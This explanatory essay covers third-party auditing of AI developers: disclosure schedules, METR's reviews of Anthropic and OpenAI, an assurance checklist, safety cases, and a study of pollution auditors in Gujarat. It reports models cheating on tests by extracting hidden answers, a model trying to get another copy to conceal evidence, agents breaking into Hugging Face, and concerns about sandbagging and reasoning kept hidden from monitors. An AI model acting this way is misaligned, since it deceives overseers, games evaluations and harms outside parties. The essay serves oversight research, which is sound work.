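# Verifiable Transparency for AI Through Trusted Auditors

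## Why an AI developer's claims need an outside auditor

In an AI audit, an outside party (the *auditor*) examines the systems, records and conduct of a company that builds AI (the *developer*), then states publicly whether the developer's claims about them are true. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence, such as a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator, or a citizen affected by the results. Independent examiners already check company accounts, aircraft and food in this way, but in AI the practice is only a few years old.

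AI developers' claims need an outside auditor because customers cannot see the evidence behind them. Suppose a developer says that its model almost never gives dangerous medical advice. The developer has test results, training records and logs of real use, but the customer sees only the claim. A second developer could publish the same claim after trying a few dozen prompts, and the customer could not tell from the wording which claim was better supported. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that careful developers pay for their safety work, while careless ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". Economists call this adverse selection. When buyers cannot see quality, the sellers who spend money on it are at a disadvantage. An earlier report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), warned of the same race to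 the bottom. It added that people who cannot check claims may drift into blind trust or blind rejection, and so use AI too much in some places and too little in others.

A developer's public claims can mislead readers even when nobody lies. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report saying that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain estimate in the unpublished version. The company's best guess was slightly under two, and it suspected that this was too high, but it also found it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than two. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, read the private version. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that Anthropic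 would have informed readers better by calling the result roughly two. The public statement was defensible but considerably firmer than what the company believed.

Outsiders sometimes do not know there is something to ask about. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic itself reported the gap in a risk report published in August. Even thorough tests of the public product would not have revealed it.

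### Four reasons not to publish everything

AI developers don't publish all their evidence for anyone to check, although that would be the obvious remedy. They have four reasons, each with some merit.

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason for a developer to withhold information. The records that would settle a question about safety often also show how the developer trains its models and where it spends its computing power, so publishing them would reveal this to competitors. Another reason is personal data. Some of the best evidence of how often a chatbot fails is in its conversations with real people, who did not agree to have strangers read their medical questions. A third is misuse, because a full account of a safeguard also shows people how to get around it. Brundage and colleagues accepted all three concerns as justified in 2020. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues expect non-public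 information to matter more over time, and note that by 2026 developers were already withholding details of how an attacker might use their models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The remaining reason for an outside auditor is that test questions have to be kept secret from the developer as well as from the public. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If someone publishes a test with its answers, the text may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then answer from memory. Researchers call this contamination. A developer can also tune a model toward questions it has seen, without improving anything the questions were meant to measure. In both cases the score rises but becomes weaker evidence, so keeping the questions secret protects the relying party.

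Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, but the 2020 report raised the concern that these reasons also give them an incentive to evade scrutiny altogether. An outsider reading a redacted page cannot tell whether it hides dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result, so an auditor has to see the unredacted text.

Even if developers published everything, most customers would still depend on experts, because few could read a training log themselves. More publication will not close the gap by itself, but that does not excuse developers from publishing more than they do now. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues think developers could and should do so.

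### The auditor as go-between

An auditor sees the confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion about it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this: the auditor may vouch for a claim, or may release the underlying information in anonymized form, for instance as totals. In the medical example, the auditor could confirm the developer's failure rate or publish a count of failures by type, without disclosing any patient's question.

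A developer's own safety staff have the access to check its claims, but they work for a company that wants to release its product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe pressure on internal teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves. Outside critics can speak freely but see very little. The case for an outside auditor is that it can have both the access and the freedom to speak.

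With an outside auditor, a relying party no longer has to believe the developer, but has to believe that the auditor was competent, saw enough, and reported honestly. Avin and colleagues therefore argue that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns, and that a failed audit must have consequences. Conflicts of interest are the most obvious way for the incentives to fail. Financial auditing has also produced what accountants call an expectations gap, in which the public takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud, although the auditor promised something more modest.

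METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much an outside auditor can learn, and how a developer's redactions can limit what others can check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two of the reasons above: the material was commercially sensitive, and it might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted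 that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

So the public got an estimate from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though it receives free use of the companies' models. Its estimate is much better than the August sentence, but readers must still take it largely on METR's word, and METR's own staff disagreed in part about how to interpret the data.

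METR's word deserves some weight partly because it has delivered unwelcome conclusions before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. A reader with only Anthropic's summary would have had trouble making most of these objections.

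### Audits, evaluations, certificates and system cards

People use several words loosely for what an auditor does, and the differences matter to anyone paying for the work.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator typically gives the model a set of questions or scenarios and analyzes the responses. The developer usually runs evaluations itself. An *audit* is broader, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. An auditor normally uses evaluations as evidence, but also asks who ran them, on which version of the model, and what happened to unpublished results.

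Evaluations alone leave many questions unanswered. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that third parties have mostly queried models through an external interface before release, which shows little about how a developer uses and guards its models internally.

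A *certificate* is a statement that a product or organization meets a given standard. It may be based on an audit, but an audit doesn't have to produce a certificate. An auditor can instead find that two claims hold and a third lacks support, which is more informative than a pass. Certificates also go out of date quickly because AI developers keep changing their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that certificates should expire or be reviewed when the conditions they were based on change.

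Finally, developers publish *system cards*, or model cards, describing their own models. These often include evaluation results, some from outside testers, though NPR found that details of how testers reached those results can be scant. A system card is a good place for an auditor to find claims, but it cannot independently verify them because the developer writes it.

### Three kinds of claim

An auditor needs something definite to check. Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can bear on. The evidence only has to make the claim more or less likely, not certain. Their examples of developers' claims range from a promise to follow the developer's own data usage rules, which someone with access to the records could test, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which nobody could test as it stands.

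Claims that are definite enough concern *performance* (how often the system fails), *procedures* (how the developer built, tested and released it) or *intentions*. The table separates two senses of "intentions", and its examples are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The model gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions about prescription drugs | A higher error rate on questions the developer has never seen |
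| Procedures | Every model went through the full set of biological-misuse tests before release | A released model with missing or late test records |
| Intentions of the developer | The developer designed the assistant to show no preference for the company's own products | An instruction or a training reward that favors those products |
| Goals of the system | The model does not try to escape human oversight while it works | Logs in which the model hides its actions or switches off monitoring |

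An AI system's performance does not reliably show whether its developer followed good procedures. A sloppy developer may get a good score by luck or through a narrow test, and a conscientious one may follow every step and still release a system that fails. Anthropic's missing filters were a procedural lapse that no failure rate for the public model would have reflected. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim (2026) found that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of building a system and its outcomes, and designed an assurance method around interviews and process reviews to fill that gap.

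Intentions are harder to verify. An auditor can look for what the developer means the system to do in design documents, instructions and training objectives, but a developer may sincerely intend one thing and train a model that appears to pursue another. Evaluators infer a model's goals from its behavior, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that because of this, researchers are already losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Mallen is more hopeful on one point. He told NPR that there is now pretty strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so to serve some very long-term goal.

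This division roughly matches a well-known older account of trust, cited in the 2020 report, in which trustworthiness rests on ability (being able to do what one promises), integrity (following through) and benevolence (meaning well). Performance claims are mostly about ability, procedural claims are mostly about integrity, and benevolence corresponds to the developer's intentions. The account was about people and organizations, and it has no obvious place for a product that appears to have its own goals.

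### From the 2020 proposal to frontier AI auditing

By 2020 dozens of organizations had published ethical principles for AI, but few outsiders could tell whether anyone followed them. Brundage and colleagues, a group of 59 authors from companies, universities and civil society, made ten recommendations for using institutions, software and hardware to make developers' claims checkable. The first was third-party auditing. Because nobody had yet settled on techniques for auditing AI, they asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. They also borrowed a way of laying out the problem from nuclear and aviation safety, which may have been their more lasting contribution. A developer states a claim, gives the evidence, and spells out the argument meant to connect the two, so that a critic can attack each separately.

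Avin and colleagues condensed this work for the journal *Science* in December 2021. They spelled out the auditor's role as a go-between and the conditions it would have to meet to earn any trust, and stressed that audits depend on developers keeping proper records. They also suggested that cryptographic methods could let an auditor verify some claims without direct access to sensitive data. They left motives mostly out of scope, but called them crucial to some aspects of trust.

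The January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues named and defined *frontier AI auditing*. The practice covers the most capable general-purpose systems, those no more than about a year behind the best. An auditor with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation matters because a developer could pass by claiming very little if auditors checked only its claims. The paper also extends the audit from the model to the whole company, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

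The paper says that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Its closest examples included METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts so that the reviewer could see what had been withheld from the public. The paper counts this review among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels.

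Practice has changed since then. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In September executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company can therefore meet the pledge by hiring an evaluator, which provides a narrower service than an auditor.

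## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

An auditor cannot check the claim "this system is reliable" until someone adds enough detail for a result to contradict it. Those details determine which records the auditor needs and how much of the auditor's findings the public can see.

### From a vague sentence to a checkable claim

DoseHelper is a hypothetical AI assistant that its developer advertises as "reliable on questions about medicines". A hospital wants to know whether its nurses can use it to look up doses.

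The claim needs to name a specific version, because one product name often covers several models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists a main model, a "thinking" model, smaller versions of both and a "pro" setting that uses more computing power, but covers most of these only in an appendix. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online reply that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 used gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that it would be good to specify this.

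The developer also has to define the use. "Questions about medicines" could mean the dose of a common painkiller or the risks of combining five drugs in pregnancy. If the developer settles on adults' usual daily doses for 500 listed drugs, the test questions should resemble what people really type. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tried to estimate how often the model would misbehave on de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. Such conversations are closer to real use than questions staff invent, although people may ask a new model different things.

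The disclosure should also include the definition of failure, which can change a result more than the choice of model does. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is roughly how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before the model fails half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

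For DoseHelper, a failure could be any dose outside the range in a named reference book. The developer must also say whether it is counting messages or conversations, since one bad answer in a ten-message conversation is a failure rate of 10% by message and 100% by conversation. It must report refusals separately, because an assistant that refuses every question never gives a wrong dose.

A maximum failure rate means little without a confidence level. If a tester asks 50 questions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at that level, the tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen questions with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. The 3,000 figure follows because, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at *n*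 = 2,995.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry condition. To make certificates expire at the right time, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues would have each one name the model version, safety settings and route of deployment on which it rests. They concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a change in an AI system has to be before it matters. DoseHelper's developer can avoid that argument by choosing a strict rule. The finished claim might read:

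> DoseHelper 3.2, as configured on November 1, 2026, answers at least 95% of English-language questions about the usual daily adult dose of the 500 listed drugs. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers give a dose outside the range in the named reference book. Both figures hold at 95% confidence. The claim lapses on May 1, 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its drug database.

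A hospital can use this claim, but its limits show that a children's ward should not. The developer made the claim checkable by narrowing it, so a buyer has to read those limits as carefully as the reported number.

Claims about procedures need dates and exceptions instead of a failure rate. For example, "We test thoroughly" becomes "since January 1, every version that reached customers had first passed the listed tests, with these two exceptions". Claims about intentions need supporting documents, such as the instructions and training rewards behind DoseHelper's answers about a sponsor's drugs.

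### A disclosure schedule

In June 2025, METR published a note called *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which its *Updates* page describes as METR's views on information "relevant for visibility into frontier AI risk". METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now sets out what the public needs to know about developers' internal work. It covers what internal incidents reveal, whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehavior, whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up research.

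The schedule below is one proposed way to divide the material, though legal duties may require more disclosure. "Regulator" includes government specialists, and "withheld" means no outsider receives the item.

| Kind | Item | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The full claim, test method, result and uncertainty | Public | Buyers need them to judge whether the result covers their own use |
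| Performance | Individual failures, raw chains of thought, results with safeguards off | Auditor only | The auditor can recount the failures; publication could expose users or help attackers |
| Performance | Usable weapon instructions that a test produced | Regulator only | Judging them takes rare expertise, and every extra copy adds risk |
| Performance | Names of the users in test conversations | Withheld | The failure rate does not depend on them |
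| Procedures | Safety policy, release rules and the number of exceptions | Public | Outsiders need a promise to compare with the company's conduct |
| Procedures | Training records, test logs, release decisions | Auditor only | They show whether staff followed the rules, but also contain trade secrets |
| Procedures | Plans for a training run above a set size | Regulator only | The run may begin before there is a product to audit, and competitors would profit from the news |
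| Procedures | Passwords and encryption keys | Withheld | An auditor can test security without keeping them |
| Intentions | What the developer wants the system to do, and whose interests it favors | Public | Users cannot otherwise tell a design choice from a fault |
| Intentions | Training rewards, hidden instructions, logs of the model working against its instructions | Auditor only | They show whether the system matches the description; publication could help people defeat safeguards |
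| Intentions | Details of a model's attack on an outside company that has not yet fixed the weakness | Regulator only | Authorities may have to act before publication is safe |
| Intentions | Names of staff who raised concerns in confidence | Withheld | Exposure would deter the next person |

Parts of this are already normal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published a policy on severe risks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, raw chains of thought, updated answers to a questionnaire and information about internal incidents. The item on large training runs resembles METR's March 2025 advice to the White House science office that the government prepare for the possibility of requiring such reports.

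Public disclosures often reveal less than they seem to. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for sharing its biological risk tests at all, but could not tell from them whether the model o1-preview met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could either. Publishing a score does not help if nobody can connect it to the claim it is meant to support. METR (2025) mentions two standards that could help. STREAM describes what companies should share to show that their evaluations were rigorous, so far for chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

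The public can still learn something about information disclosed only to an auditor. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR recommended that Anthropic summarize some redacted material on how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic kept the figure private but disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the improvement, so readers at least learned what kind of evidence METR had used.

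The developer should also give the auditor a list of everything it is withholding, with reasons. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors draw an adverse inference, as accounting standards already provide. The auditor would count the missing evidence against the claim.

The schedule must also require the auditor's conclusion to be made public, even when the evidence is confidential. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

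### The incentive not to look

The more a developer has to disclose about its problems, the more reason it has to avoid looking for them. A company that never searches its logs for deception has none to report, so its public record looks cleaner than that of a competitor that searched hard. This is a serious objection to disclosure rules, especially those based on incident counts.

Developers may also have reasons to withhold what they do find. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding". It suggests that a company might want to be the only one ready for a future law, hide a safety method because using it would cost too much, or fear that research on catastrophic risks would bring bad publicity. These are hypotheses about motives and don't show how often companies act on them.

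Developers should have to disclose how they searched for incidents as well as what they found. A report of no incidents is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger if the auditor knows which conversations the monitors covered, what the monitors could detect, and how often they missed a planted example. In October 2025, METR similarly advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers, because a failure to find incidents would then be more convincing.

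An auditor can also give a company credit for disclosing problems. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR took the disclosure as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behavior. It added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to escape detection. This kind of credit reduces the penalty a company faces for looking for problems. But a company might report a few mild incidents to appear candid, so the auditor still needs to see the logs from which the company chose them.

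### METR's assurance checklist

Some facts that could invalidate an audit's conclusion aren't in any document the auditor would think to request. METR therefore lists the assumptions behind its conclusion and asks the developer to confirm or deny each one and briefly explain why. It introduced this assurance checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test and monitoring results were not misleading.

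METR redacted the specific wording from its GPT-5 report, as Sato confirmed, but in its October 2025 review it printed the list it had given Anthropic. The list concerns a model's ability to act autonomously and do AI research. Anthropic's answers remain private, and when the review came out, METR had been able to check them with only one employee.

**Hidden reductions of capability.** Anthropic had to say whether it had trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce these abilities. If it had, a low score would show only that the ability was suppressed. Someone might recover it with a little further training, and METR would have called a dangerous model weak. The concern is with silent reductions because a developer may have good reasons to remove an ability, and an auditor who knows about the removal can try to reverse it.

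METR asked about surprising features it had not heard of, such as new ways of using more computing power on an answer, learning that continues during use, or a scratchpad shared by many copies of the model. Suppose METR tests one copy alone and finds that it loses track of long tasks. If copies inside the company share a scratchpad, that finding does not apply to the system the company runs.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. METR wanted confirmation that the model did not perform an especially large amount of computation between visible tokens, and that its only way to think for longer was the chain of thought METR could read. Otherwise the model might work out that it was in a test and decide to underperform without writing about it, and transcripts with no sign of such reasoning would be poor evidence that it hadn't occurred.

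Several assumptions concern whether the model's chain of thought can be taken at face value. METR asked whether Anthropic had altered or summarized the reasoning, trained the model to make it pleasing to human readers, or penalized the model for writing about deception, cheating or deliberate underperformance. It also asked whether the reasoning was less readable or less faithful than that of other models. Penalizing a model for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat without mentioning it, and a lack of suspicious reasoning would then be only weak evidence that the model isn't cheating.

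This part of the list proved useful. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR then objected to one of Anthropic's arguments, because a model under such pressure could learn to keep misaligned reasoning out of its text. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

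METR asked whether anyone had seen the model "play dumb" or try to distort its results at any point in training, including in earlier versions. Anthropic also had to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected this. Otherwise, a developer that never looked could truthfully say it had seen nothing. METR also asked for any other known reason to distrust the results, and any other information researchers would consider essential. METR needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and results from a model that holds back give only a lower limit. The broad wording also prevents the developer from claiming that nobody asked if a problem comes out later.

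**Equal access.** The remaining assumptions concern METR's access relative to that of Anthropic's staff. METR needed enough access and information to roughly match the best performance anyone at the company had seen. It had to know about any special tools, settings or prompting methods, and see raw reasoning instead of summaries. If staff had a better setup, METR measured a weaker system than the one in use. If METR saw only summaries, they may have left out reasoning that would have worried it.

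Much of the list depends on what the developer knows, so an honest developer can confirm every item and still be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer on training pressure shows. The answers narrow the ways a conclusion could fail, but they don't replace tests. An auditor in another field would need a different list. For DoseHelper, it should include whether the developer had trained the model on questions from the reference book used for grading.

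### Four ways a true finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor treats a part, such as one model tested alone, as if it showed the risk of the whole. They describe four versions, and each calls for a different disclosure.

*Portfolio blindness* occurs when the auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also have research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An audit of the public chatbot alone would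 not have covered those agents. The auditor needs an inventory of every significant model and system, with its users, permissions and safeguards. To check that the inventory is complete, the auditor also needs records of how the company used its computing power, though at lower levels of assurance it will probably have to take those records on trust.

*Configuration drift* makes a finding out of date even when the model stays the same. The developer may relax a filter, connect a new tool, change the hidden instructions or send some users to another model at busy times. The remedy is a full description of the tested configuration and a log of every later change. DoseHelper's expiry condition works only if somebody outside the company hears about the new drug database.

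Safe components can also form an unsafe system. A model might refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with the same project when someone splits it into harmless-looking pieces, or when software lets the model take a long series of actions. Conversely, good controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use. So the developer should disclose how the parts connect, what each can do to the others, and the results of tests on the assembled system, not just on its components.

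The remaining error is a *boundary mismatch in security*. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its training systems or stored models exposed. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without any of the public safeguards. An auditor therefore needs to know where the weights are, who can access them, and what past security tests found. Most of this belongs in the auditor-only rows, because publishing the weak points would help thieves.

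### Safety cases

A *safety case* organizes the developer's failure rates, checklist answers, inventories and logs to show that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It uses the structure of claims, evidence and connecting arguments described in the 2020 report, which drew on nuclear and aviation safety. Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to areas such as cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

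The top claim in DoseHelper's case would be that nurses at a particular hospital can safely use it to look up adult doses. To support this, the developer might claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are wrong and that nurses notice nine out of ten wrong answers. Together, these figures imply fewer than 1 unnoticed error in 10,000 answers. But the developer also needs to argue that the figures apply to this use. If the hospital measured how well nurses catch ordinary typing mistakes, the result may not hold for an AI's mistakes, which could be much more plausible.

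Safety cases can also be built in other ways. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. DoseHelper's claim is of the second kind. The paper also describes comparative arguments, which argue that a system is no worse than a human or technical baseline. The hospital might prefer that approach if its nurses already make mistakes with the printed reference book, though any weakness in the baseline would then weaken the safety case too.

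Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report had a similar structure. It examined nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe, from poisoning a later model's training data to influencing decisions in a government. Three general claims supported its overall conclusion: the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR could therefore grade the reasoning and evidence for each claim separately. It agreed with the overall conclusion but criticized Anthropic for not making clear which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Any safety case should identify its critical evidence so that the auditor knows what to check first.

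A tidy argument can also hide bad work. Safety engineers speak of "paper safety" when a company writes a safety case only to confirm a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI risks this, because it focuses on the moment of deployment and argues from clean test results that a finished model is safe. They compare this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They also criticize a published example of an AI safety case that claims a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cites evidence without explaining how it supports the claim.

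Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they discuss, is more skeptical. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development. A team told to argue that its product is safe will tend to notice whatever supports the argument, even if it starts early. But starting early does leave a record of what the team worried about before it had a product to defend. DoseHelper's developer should start its safety case when it chooses the training data, and the auditor should ask to see the hazards listed at that point, including any that were later removed.

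## Choosing and paying an auditor people can believe

A hospital that receives a clean report on DoseHelper cannot tell from the report whether the auditor would ever have refused to sign one. A short calculation shows what that doubt costs. Let *p* be the chance, before any audit, that the developer's claim is true. A real audit passes a true claim with probability *t* and mistakenly passes a false one with probability *m*. Finally, let *c* be the chance that the auditor would pass anything, whether from greed, friendship or fear of losing the client. A claim passes either because it met such an auditor or because a real audit approved it, so:

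> P(pass | true) = c + (1 − c)t
>
> P(pass | false) = c + (1 − c)m

Bayes' rule combines these into the figure the hospital wants, the chance that a claim is true given that it passed:

> P(true | pass) = p[c + (1 − c)t] ÷ { p[c + (1 − c)t] + (1 − p)[c + (1 − c)m] }

With invented values of *p* = 0.7, *t* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.2, a clean report raises the hospital's confidence from 0.70 to 0.92 if the auditor is certainly honest (*c* = 0). If *c* is 0.3, the report raises it only to 0.84, and if *c* is 1, it stays at 0.70.

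Better testing cannot make up for a suspect auditor. With *c* at 0.3, halving *m* to 0.1 raises the chance that a passed claim is true from 0.84 to 0.86, and even a test that never passed a false claim would raise it only to 0.88. But an auditor who passes everything never writes an unfavorable report, so with these values a failed audit cuts the chance that the claim is true to 0.13, however common such auditors are.

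It matters a good deal who picks the auditor, because a developer with something to hide has more reason to look for a pliable one. The formula assumes that true and false claims are equally likely to reach such an auditor, so it can overstate confidence in a clean report. Suppose that 60% of false claims go to pliable auditors and no true ones do. Only 18% of all audits are then worthless, yet confidence after a clean report falls to 0.77. If 18% of true claims and 18% of false claims went to pliable auditors instead, it would be 0.87.

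### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has measured *c* for AI auditors, but four economists came close for pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports their two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

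But the plants chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

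- They assigned each plant an auditor by lot.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

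Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings in both groups.

Under the old rules, the audit reports were badly wrong. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, most of them just below it. Re-checks found that 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with auditors reporting 39% of plants just under the particle limit when re-checks found 14% in that range.

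We can roughly repeat the hospital's calculation with these figures. At plants under the old rules, re-checks found about 56% of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85%. A reported pass was therefore correct at most 66% of the time, not much better than the 56% a reader could have assumed without an audit. For the treated plants, the same calculation gives a maximum of 92%.

Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors volunteering for better-paid work.

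Treated plants also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's records show that it kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, which may explain this. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group contribute a lot to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

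Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect, though something else could have changed at the turn of the year. They also warn that two years is a short time and that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

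### What could carry over to AI

Someone other than the developer could assign AI auditors, by lottery or another method. Yearly rotation would be wasteful, because an auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains and guards its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as accounting, where auditors must first learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Because the developer would be giving people it did not choose access to its most sensitive systems, any lottery should draw only from auditors who have already passed security checks.

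The flat fee is easy to copy if whoever sets it knows what a proper audit costs. A fee below that cost is a warning sign in any design.

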